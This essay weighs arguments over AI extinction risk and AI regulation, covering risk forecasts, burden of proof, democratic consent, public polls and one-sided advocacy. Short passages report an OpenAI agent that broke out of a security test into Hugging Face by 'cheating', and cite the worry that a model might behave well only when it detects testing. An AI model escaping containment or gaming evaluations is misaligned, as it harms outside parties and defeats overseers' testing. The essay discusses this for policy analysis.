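Insurers estimate a driver's chance of crashing by counting crashes among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice is harder for a country leaving the euro, which forecasters could compare with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

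A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of AI.

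That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | A quarter of the group was at or below | Median | A quarter of the group was at or above |
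|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record should not persuade a sceptic, because nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred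 would involve a true chance below 1%, and even then the two answers would be close.

This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. A tester who asked only about very unlikely events would need far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, they should expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none will. But forecasts of extinction still can't be tested this way, because a good record on elections and epidemics wouldn't show that someone was good at predicting superintelligence, and nobody would be alive to score a correct prediction that everyone would die.

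Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

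### Do governments need a number?

Someone who works for a forecasting website replied that words such as "unlikely" mean very different things to different people, and that numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds. They gave the example of an imaginary sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If such a shutdown happened, the sceptic would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand.

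These numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand makes the risk at least one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times the sceptic's figure. The mistake supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "very low".

The same writer points out that forecasters on the site put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspaper articles contradicted one another. The invasion began on February 24. This shows that forecasts of rare events can be useful, but not that anyone can forecast extinction, because there have been many invasions and everybody knew the answer within weeks. And even if a forecast is the best guess available, the programmer can't necessarily be expected to accept it as a reason for losing work.

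Several readers thought that Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn the wrong conclusion from uncertainty. If nobody can estimate the risk, one asked, how can they be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it? They had promised to argue for this in a later essay, but it doesn't follow from the claim that the risk is unknowable. Another reader replied that stopping AI might also do enormous harm that nobody was counting. Someone else imagined a spaceship landing. No one would have data on how dangerous the aliens were, but people would expect the government to keep them away from the public until it knew more.

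Governments restrict things without knowing exactly how dangerous they are. Regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows it is safe enough, even though nobody knows beforehand how likely it is to kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a law shouldn't rest on a made-up percentage, but it can rest on other reasons that people can check.

Even a reliable estimate of the risk wouldn't be enough to choose a policy. Another reader noted that officials also need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. For example, a 10% chance of extinction is no argument for a pause if the chance would still be 10% after the pause.

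### The people who bear the risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge opening and asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI deciding whether to release a new model. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, far more lives are at stake, and the people at risk are not asked.

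Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone can object to being put in danger because an AI company believes it won't, just as the programmer objects to losing a livelihood because of other people's beliefs about AI. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the first objection, accusing the companies of tyranny for building such a technology without asking anyone. It quotes Altman saying in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new board, but OpenAI never did this.

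The two complaints differ somewhat, because a company that trains a model doesn't threaten anybody with prison, and Rawls was writing about state power. But a government that allows the training has also made a decision for everyone, and its police will protect the data centre. A reasonable person could also reject the company's hope of curing diseases, since that too is a forecast without a reference class.

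Häggström asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Individual consent, the kind doctors ask of patients, wouldn't work because if each of eight billion people could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affected many of them. In 2025, he thought that AI risk wasn't a central issue in elections and that voters weren't well informed about it.

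His argument supports restricting people who impose a serious risk on others. It gives much less support to restricting the programmer, who adapts models to write advertisements for a bakery. An advocate of that restriction would have to show that publishing model weights contributes to the danger, and that a narrower rule wouldn't be enough.

### Who has to prove what?

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want to limit freedom. They consider why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it, because high estimates are the ones used to justify restrictions. Häggström thinks that before releasing a model, AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

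Either burden could be impossible to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that by the time there is concrete evidence of a risk to humanity's existence, it may be too late to act, so advocates who must first prove the danger may never be able to do so in time. Developers may be unable to prove safety either. Häggström argues that no amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. If he is right, a law requiring proof of safety would in practice be a ban, and its supporters should say so openly.

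It makes more sense for the burden of proof to depend on how much a law restricts people. Incident reports take little effort and would be useful even if extinction were impossible, so they meet the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor set for good policy. A licence for the few companies training the largest models needs evidence that such models can do serious harm. A law that sends people to prison for 20 years, or stops scientists from publishing, needs much stronger evidence. A conditional pause needs less evidence than an immediate one because, as Karnofsky recognized, even doubters can accept it.

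The size of the possible harm matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, reports that many of the risk-management frameworks used by governments and industries would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and would probably require action to reduce it. This is a good argument against requiring near certainty before acting. But the study also reports that biases may have inflated some of the experts' judgements, and that these judgements agree with forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. That uncertainty matters because a 1% risk may call for a different law from a 10% risk.

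### What has changed since 2024

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, most arguments about losing control of AI concerned systems that didn't exist. But in July 2026, an OpenAI agent undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026).

Experts disagreed with the headlines that called the agent rogue. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent did what it was asked to do, and that its way of doing it "was to cheat, basically". On his account the agent had no wish to rebel, which is somewhat reassuring, but the people at Hugging Face still had their systems broken into. Safety advocates have long feared AI that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody intended, which it can do without hating anyone.

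Part of the case no longer depends on speculation, because anybody can now point to a real agent that got out of a test and harmed an outside company. That incident can justify a law requiring secure testing and prompt reports of escapes, much as the parasite justifies a ban on infected pork. The programmer could accept such a law while still thinking the idea of extinction absurd.

The incident is much weaker evidence for a worldwide ban. It doesn't show that an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it, or that it would kill people if it could. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that after one break-in, forecasters have a first case of failed containment but still no cases of extinction. Laboratory findings of models acting against their developers' intentions, some of which Häggström cites, support the first half of the argument for extinction more than the second.

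*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October 2026 even leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. This makes it harder to dismiss the fear as ignorance of the technology, but these leaders have no better method than anyone else for estimating the risk as a percentage.

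Advocates could also rely less on the most disputed part of their case. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks many people find it implausible that an AI would escape control, and then wrongly conclude that humanity is in no danger. For Nielsen (2025), the deeper problem is that superintelligence would give its users great power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. A voter can understand the danger of people with better weapons without believing anything about the goals of machines. Misuse may therefore be a better public reason for some restrictions, provided advocates really are worried about it.

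### Should the public decide which risks to take?

Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, partly because it might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his own limit, but he notes that if every new model carried a 2% risk, a few dozen releases (35, to be exact) would make extinction more likely than survival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes an older division of labour, in which experts estimate the risk and democratic deliberation sets the acceptable limit.

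Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the academic study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) has left the public out. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) argues that three uncommon beliefs dominate the field. Transhumanists value changing humans into something with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible, including the wellbeing of people who might otherwise never exist. Strong longtermists think that, for some choices, the effects on the distant future matter most.

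These beliefs influence what scholars count as a disaster. Under one influential definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never made major technological progress, an outcome many people would call a success. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to give a tiny minority special influence over humanity's fate, though they don't claim that unpopular views are false. They note that less than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. They want the field to include a wider range of people and to let the public help judge its policies, through deliberation as well as surveys.

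In 2021 they thought the field was too reluctant to consider bans. It called AI the greatest danger but recommended research into building advanced AI safely, rather than recommending moratoriums or asking citizens what they wanted. They suspected that some scholars were unwilling to give up a technology that those scholars' ideal future required. Since 2023 many people who fear extinction have called for a pause or a ban, so this criticism now applies to fewer of them. The worry about a minority deciding for everyone applies to those who would ban AI as well as to those who would build it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies, arguing that many people developing AI lean towards a utilitarianism that most of the public doesn't share.

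Cremer and Kemp also suggest studying the danger of extinction separately from theories about how good the distant future could be. This would help advocates meet Rawls's requirement. Almost everyone can accept "this might kill you and your children" as a reason for a law if the evidence is good, but few would accept an argument about trillions of digital minds in other galaxies. Häggström, who has some sympathy for longtermism, now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI for much the same reason.

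But the public may be bad at this kind of decision. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's theory to question whether justice requires democracy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents, beliefs or generation. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons point out that people who didn't know their generation would also want every earlier one to have avoided destroying humanity.

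Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always the best system for this. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so voters have little reason to study difficult subjects or correct their political prejudices. Politicians who want to win the next election have little reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that may be decades away. Porter and Gibbons accept that other systems might have even worse flaws, but they think it would be unwise to assume that democracy will always do best. They want to allow experiments with systems that give more power to informed people or choose officials by lot, so long as these systems protect all the other basic liberties.

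Porter and Gibbons claim only that existential risk gives people some reason to drop the requirement of democracy. They accept that other reasons might outweigh this one, and they don't claim that any other system would do better. They also admit that people disagree about whether AI is an existential risk, and they rest their case on less controversial dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. An advocate can't use their argument to justify letting AI experts overrule voters, because Rawls's imaginary choosers may rely only on uncontroversial general facts, and the danger from AI is controversial. Porter and Gibbons do cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, but AI accounts for the largest part of that figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of this kind.

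Another problem with the proposed experiments is that people who give up the vote can't be sure of getting it back. In a democracy, voters who dislike the result of a new policy can elect someone to end it. The experiments also wouldn't show clearly which system was best at preventing extinction because, as Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, people can't wait for a catastrophe and compare results. And as Estlund argued, knowing more doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

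Choosing people by lot could address some of both pairs' concerns without abolishing elections. A legislature could pick a few hundred citizens at random, pay them to spend several weeks questioning experts who disagree about AI, and ask them how much risk they would accept and for what benefits. Such a panel would be better informed than most voters and more representative than a conference on existential risk, and its members wouldn't have to worry about re-election. If the panel only gave advice, voters could still remove the legislators who made the final decision.

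### What Americans tell pollsters

Truthdig predicts that the public would probably vote to shut down the whole effort to build more powerful AI if it could. Polls suggest that most Americans want something milder. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

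A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, seems to contradict this. Just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Somebody who mainly wants AI to slow down may support a pause when asked about it separately, but choose a slowdown when offered both. Opinion may also have changed between the two polls, but campaigners who cite only the poll showing more support for a pause are leaving out important evidence.

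Other questions use wording that makes agreement easy. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Surprisingly, only 63% said yes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would refuse such a guarantee, but it is harder to establish what they would give up to get it.

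Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards is better because it mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet such standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes while 9% said no. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. "Somewhat concerned" is a low bar, since it might describe a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own, which fits Nielsen's advice.

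In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, while 12% wanted less. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), almost half of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, so many people who support restrictions probably object more to how companies are developing AI than to the technology itself.

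These majorities make restrictions more legitimate in one important way. They show that a law requiring safety standards wouldn't impose a small group's beliefs on an unwilling country, which is the outcome Cremer and Kemp feared. Legislators who pass such a law can fairly say they are doing what most voters want.

A poll isn't a vote, however, and the people who answer it don't have to read a bill or live with the result. Someone may want AI to slow down without wanting programmers to lose work or the government to track every large purchase of chips. In Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry, but those experts would need legal powers from the government, which respondents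 trusted less.

Even a well-informed majority must give the minority reasons. If 80% of voters wanted to ban a small religion, that wouldn't make the ban legitimate. The programmer's case is different because publishing model weights can affect other people's safety, and a legislature may regulate it on that ground. But the legislature should be able to tell the programmer what harm the rule is meant to prevent, what evidence there is for that harm, and why a rule covering only the most capable models wouldn't be enough. If it can, the programmer may still vote against the law and campaign for its repeal, but has much less reason to call it illegitimate.

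All these polls are also American. They can help to justify an American law, but they don't show that people consent in countries that would be bound by a treaty they never signed.

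## How can a reader tell whether a policy case is one-sided?

Legislators can't honestly tell the programmer why a ban on open models is worthwhile unless someone has told them its drawbacks. They usually hear about it from people who have already taken a side, and both sides have reasons to leave things out. Most readers can't check every technical claim, but they can often notice when an argument gives only the benefits of a ban or only the drawbacks.

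### Why a good policy still has drawbacks

The economist Robin Hanson proposed shops that could sell products the government had banned. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. Some people took this as an argument for regulation. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007), Yudkowsky explained that he was only making a factual prediction, which supporters of the shops should accept as readily as anyone else.

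When people argue about a fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, strong evidence should mostly point one way, because only one answer is true. A policy has many effects, and there is no reason to expect them all to be good. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal to let shops sell banned products, under which a mother might buy a sulfuric acid drink and die. He thinks people find such mixed effects uncomfortable, so they deny that anyone would die or decide that customers who ignore a warning label deserve to. He would rather hear a supporter say that the drink causes a horrible death, that the mother didn't deserve it, and that the shops should open anyway because the benefits are greater.

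People who fear AI can confuse questions of fact with questions of policy. Somebody might reasonably find the evidence overwhelming that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But whether to forbid a programmer to use open models is a policy question, and the programmer loses money under the ban even if the fear is correct.

Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that the wisest policy lies halfway between the two most popular ones. Some policies are much better than the alternatives, but one reader of the essay pointed out that people rarely debate those. So if many informed people oppose a policy and its supporters mention no drawbacks, the supporters have probably left some out.

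### Five favourable studies out of how many?

Someone who wants a particular conclusion can report only the evidence that supports it without saying anything false. This is called filtered evidence. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely. He flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose those three flips before seeing any results, the chance that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If he always reports every head, the same report implies that the other seven flips were tails, and the chance falls to 6%.

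Policy research has the same problem. Suppose a study of some policy has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the policy is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. A reader starts at even odds and then sees five favourable studies. Each study multiplies the odds that the policy is good by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, so five multiply them by about 16.4. If these are the only studies anyone has run, the reader should be about 94% sure that the policy is good.

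Now suppose that researchers ran ten studies and an advocate showed the reader only five favourable ones. The advocate would have done this whenever at least five of the ten were favourable, so that is all the reader has learned. It would happen about 95% of the time with a good policy and 37% of the time with a bad one. The odds that the policy is good therefore rise by a factor of only 2.6, which takes the probability from 50% to about 72%.

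If the reader then learns that the other five studies were unfavourable, the probability drops again. An unfavourable result has a 30% chance if the policy is good and a 60% chance if it is bad, so each one halves the odds. Five of them divide the odds of 16.4 to 1 by 32, leaving a probability of about 34% that the policy is good. The reader should now think the policy is probably bad, even though the advocate's five studies were all genuine.

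| What the reader knows | Chance that the policy is good |
|---|---|
| Researchers ran five studies, all favourable | 94% |
| An advocate picked five favourable studies from ten | 72% |
| An advocate picked five favourable studies from twenty | 51% |
| Of ten studies, five were favourable and five unfavourable | 34% |
| An advocate who wanted to show five could find only three in ten | 4% |

The numbers are invented, and real studies often share the same mistakes, so several of them together are weaker evidence than in this calculation. But a reader should ask how many studies the advocate had to choose from, because with twenty available, the advocate could nearly always find five good results even for a bad policy.

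The last row of the table supports a point that dkl9 (2023) made in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. False claims are harder to argue for convincingly, so a skilled advocate's good argument is still a little evidence for their claim. By the same reasoning, a weak argument from someone who had every chance to find a better one is evidence against their claim.

Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two opposed advocates, each with a motive to present what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but less well on complicated questions. AI policy has more than two possible answers, and someone who hears only from supporters of a worldwide ban and supporters of no rules at all may learn little about other options, such as incident reporting.

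He also warns that people can use filtering as an excuse to ignore any argument they dislike. Someone who already knows the best arguments on their own side has no reason to imagine more whenever an opponent speaks. Suspicion of filtering is most useful to someone who is new to a subject and has heard from only one side, which is the position of most legislators when an AI lobbyist first visits.

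### The argument over the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy's licensing plan led to an unusually detailed argument about hidden drawbacks. Thomas Larsen (2023), the group's director, announced the plan on August 28 in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*. The announcement was much more open about its aims than most advocacy of the time, and Leahy and Alfour would have had little reason to call it cowardly. It described a "stop button for AI", including emergency powers to shut down frontier development, and explained that the group told politicians its reason was the risk of extinction.

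Larsen had written that the plan would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who had counted the thousands of Llama 2 versions on Hugging Face, called this misleading. He expected future open image generators to exceed the plan's limit on training text as well, so hobbyists who customise them would need official approval too. Because he also expected people to express themselves more and more through such models, he saw the licences as a power to censor.

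Another critic called the claim a lie. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also writes about AI policy, considered it more likely that the Center hadn't thought hard about its thresholds, and said critics could help by explaining the problem. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI, replied that this would also be damning, because an organisation is supposed to think about laws before proposing them.

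Larsen reworded the claim to mention people working with the big laboratories' models, and pointed out that most AI development involves small systems for tasks such as weather forecasting. The original claim may therefore be literally true, but it is still uninformative. A rule could affect every developer of language models without affecting most AI developers, just as a ban on violins wouldn't affect most musicians. One critic noted that about 2,000 of that year's 15,000 AI preprints seemed to be about language models, and that people had downloaded the most popular version of Llama 2 more than 500,000 times.

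Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, thought the new wording avoided the issue. She also noticed Larsen's promise that if the claim turned out to be untrue, the Center would either rethink its proposals or "remove this claim from our advocacy efforts". Removing the claim would make the advocacy more accurate, but the proposals would still require the hobbyists to get licences.

The blogger 1a3orn objected that the Center showed no sign of having looked for possible harms. A company learns of its mistakes when it loses customers, but a bad law can stay in force uncorrected for years. An agency with authority over thousands of harmless models might become hated for examining each one, or useless because it approves them all. A commenter called gallabytes worried that official safety standards would be years out of date, or six months in an emergency.

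One supporter of the plan couldn't think of a safety technique that regulators would plausibly ban. Someone replied that language models might be among the safest ways to build capable AI, and that restricting them could push developers towards riskier systems, much as environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power had backfired. The supporter agreed that this kind of mistake was plausible but doubted this example, because the plan would restrict the riskier systems too.

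Larsen made many concessions. Besides dropping the rule on training data, he planned tiers in which developers of weaker models would only have to report. He wrote that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. He had set the test score at 70% because Llama 2, which anyone could already download, scored 68.9%. He also admitted that the whole project might do damage and that some senior people he had consulted had doubts about it.

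These admissions make it harder to believe that he meant to deceive anyone. But he made them in replies to critics, so a congressional aide who read only the announcement would have missed them. One commenter praised the Center for publishing exact thresholds and then changing one. That praise is fair, because Pope could not have counted anything if the Center had asked only for "sensible oversight of the most powerful models."

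One participant, who apologised for sounding bitter, complained more broadly that LessWrong had long brought together people who thought doom was likely, people who thought it a small risk worth studying, and people who simply found intelligence interesting, but that those with the greatest fears were now pushing for laws. The participant thought they mentioned side effects almost solely to play them down, and wanted to read a proposal from one of these organisations without automatically expecting that it "will hide things from me". Another person, who thought doom quite likely, disagreed with many of the examples and felt no duty to soften their views to keep the group together. That reply answers a demand for moderation, but the participant had asked for an honest list of drawbacks.

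The Center stopped most of its work in 2025 for lack of money, according to Longterm Wiki.

### Birds and a factory

One commenter felt sad about the discussion, even though the critics' points seemed right. Most of the critics didn't believe that AI would cause a catastrophe, so fixing the thresholds would not have won them over. Their disbelief also gave them a reason to mention only the plan's drawbacks, just as the Center had a reason to mention only its benefits. The commenter quoted an example from *Assume Bad Faith*, an essay by Zack Davis.

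In Davis's example, a factory owner wants to expand onto a wetland and an environmentalist wants to stop it. The commission deciding the case can protect birds but not wetlands. The factory emits a small amount of a gas called Examplene, so the environmentalist presents research showing that Examplene makes birds sad. The owner replies that newer research shows it makes them happy, and that the earlier scientists mistook laughter for tears. Neither cares much how the birds feel. They are fighting over land but have to disguise it as a disagreement about birds, which leaves everyone else knowing less about birds.

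Davis suggests two ways of dealing with suspected motives. People can discuss only the arguments, treating motives as off topic without pretending that everyone is sincere. Or they can question one another's motives as well, which he calls "full-contact psychoanalysis". When this goes well, it becomes a negotiation in which both sides admit what they want and may find a deal that suits them, such as expanding the factory onto a car park instead. Davis thinks this is difficult to do well and that most people should usually keep to the arguments.

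Focusing on the arguments worked fairly well in the dispute over the Center. Anyone could check Pope's count of models, regardless of his views on extinction, and Larsen dropped a threshold because of such objections. Another commenter said that a policy's flaws are still flaws even if the person pointing them out has other reasons to dislike it.

But this approach can't reveal evidence that nobody has mentioned. A member of the commission who hears only from the factory owner may find every study accurate and still be misled. Knowing what the owner wants helps, because it suggests what evidence might be missing, in this case studies of unhappy birds. A suspected motive is still a poor reason to reject the evidence the owner has presented.

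### Could regulation make extinction more likely?

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn described the kind of cost that the Center had left out. 1a3orn argues that proposing an AI policy without looking for its downsides is "closer to propaganda than actual policy work", then tells four short stories about well-meant rules that go wrong.

In one scenario, Alice works on safety at an AI company and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. A federal agency won't approve the model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Her manager tells her to fix only that problem or lose her job. In another scenario, a small team can't get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless study of how AI models work inside, while defence contractors get permission because the forms suit them.

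The other stories are about whole countries. In one, a terrifying film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies. Researchers and technology move to countries that worry less about safety, and a few years later the danger is back. In another, Congress bans powerful open models, so everybody has to rent AI from the largest companies, which use the profits to take over most of the economy.

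1a3orn doesn't expect all of this to happen, and some of the stories contradict one another. 1a3orn uses them to show patterns, some of which have precedents. American environmental law, for example, has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable projects. The stories about Alice and the small team are the most convincing, since agencies often enforce what is easy to measure. All four stories depend on an agency that can refuse permission or a law that bans something, so they are much weaker objections to California's reporting duties, which don't let an official refuse anyone computing power.

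The essay is also one-sided because it doesn't compare these dangers with the catastrophes that a working regulator might prevent. People who favour regulation raised this problem in April 2024, in comments on a similar essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that advocates knew full well that regulation often goes wrong, and supported it because they thought a world without it was in even more danger. Richard Ngo doubted that they had thought much about how regulation goes wrong. A commenter called Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the serious policy people they knew could name the obvious ways that rules might backfire. Ngo said he meant enough thought to produce a paper, a talk or even a blog post, and that he hadn't seen any.

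Ngo's standard is the right one for readers, because a legislator learns nothing from drawbacks that advocates discuss only among themselves. Kokotajlo also objected that he had raised the danger of companies capturing their regulators many times in conversations with Ngo. That shows he had thought about the danger, but a legislator would not have heard those conversations.

The same thread contains a good example of weighing a downside openly. Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7% of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of up to 0.7% of everyone alive, or about 56 million people. To be worthwhile, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is generous to opponents of a pause, since even a very capable AI wouldn't end all death in its first year. Kokotajlo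 nevertheless accepted that threshold for anyone concerned mainly with people alive now. He thought a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett couldn't accept so large an effect because he put the total risk at not much more than 10%, but he found it plausible that a pause would meet the 0.7-point threshold. They still disagreed, but a reader could see that the answer depended on how much a pause would reduce the risk.

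### Following the footnotes

1a3orn's other essay on the subject, *Propaganda or Science*, examined whether published research supported the claim that open AI models would help terrorists make biological weapons. 1a3orn looked up the works cited for this claim in a paper on open models from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI and didn't find them convincing. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that some AI researchers had shared the essay.

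Missing comparisons were a large part of the problem. In one experiment, people tried to get an AI model to help them obtain a dangerous pathogen, but no group had only a search engine, so nobody could tell whether the model had added anything. The experimenters later agreed that their results didn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but they stood by their main point, which was about more capable future models.

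1a3orn also thought that a real policy paper would compare the possible harms and benefits of open models, and acknowledge if the proposed alternatives would provide only a small part of those benefits. 1a3orn considered a paper that didn't do this a "puff piece".

One reader, replying under *Propaganda or Science*, agreed that the models of the time didn't seem very useful to terrorists and that the research looked biased, but thought 1a3orn had exaggerated in a few places or understated the case for worrying. 1a3orn conceded that the Centre's paper was largely about future models and that the essay should have paid more attention to this. But 1a3orn added that the paper discussed dangers that might be indefinitely far away and then recommended policies to start soon. Readers of any document about AI can check whether the dangers it describes are as near as the policies it recommends. Evidence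 about a future model may justify preparing a law, but it doesn't show that today's models need one.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom AI tools help most. An experiment with trained biologists may reveal little about amateurs.

A numerical estimate is easier to check when its author explains where it came from. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than keeping such models closed and well guarded. It reasons that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that these open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about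 0.33%, or the pandemics would have to be deadlier than COVID-19. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, but a sceptic can dispute particular numbers instead of guessing at the reasoning.

### Does it pay to mention the other side?

Advocates may leave out drawbacks because they think mentioning them loses support. Psychologists have tested this belief since the Second World War. In 1945, Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. One talk also gave some reasons to expect a shorter war. The two were about equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had expected a short war, and the one-sided talk worked better on those who already expected a long one.

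Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis (1953) then tested what happens when the audience later hears from an opponent. They told students that the Soviet Union wouldn't be able to make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. Some students heard a one-sided version of this message, and others heard a version that mentioned opposing arguments. A week later, some students from each group heard the opposite case. Among these students, the one-sided version lost nearly all its effect, while the other version kept most of it. This matters to anyone lobbying on AI, because a legislator will almost certainly hear from the other side before voting.

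How the speaker handles the objection also matters. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of about a hundred studies. Outside advertising, messages that mentioned opposing arguments and answered them were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that left them unanswered were less persuasive. An advocate who says licensing would burden hobbyists and then changes the subject may therefore lose support, but one who explains why the burden is worthwhile, or how to reduce it, will probably gain some.

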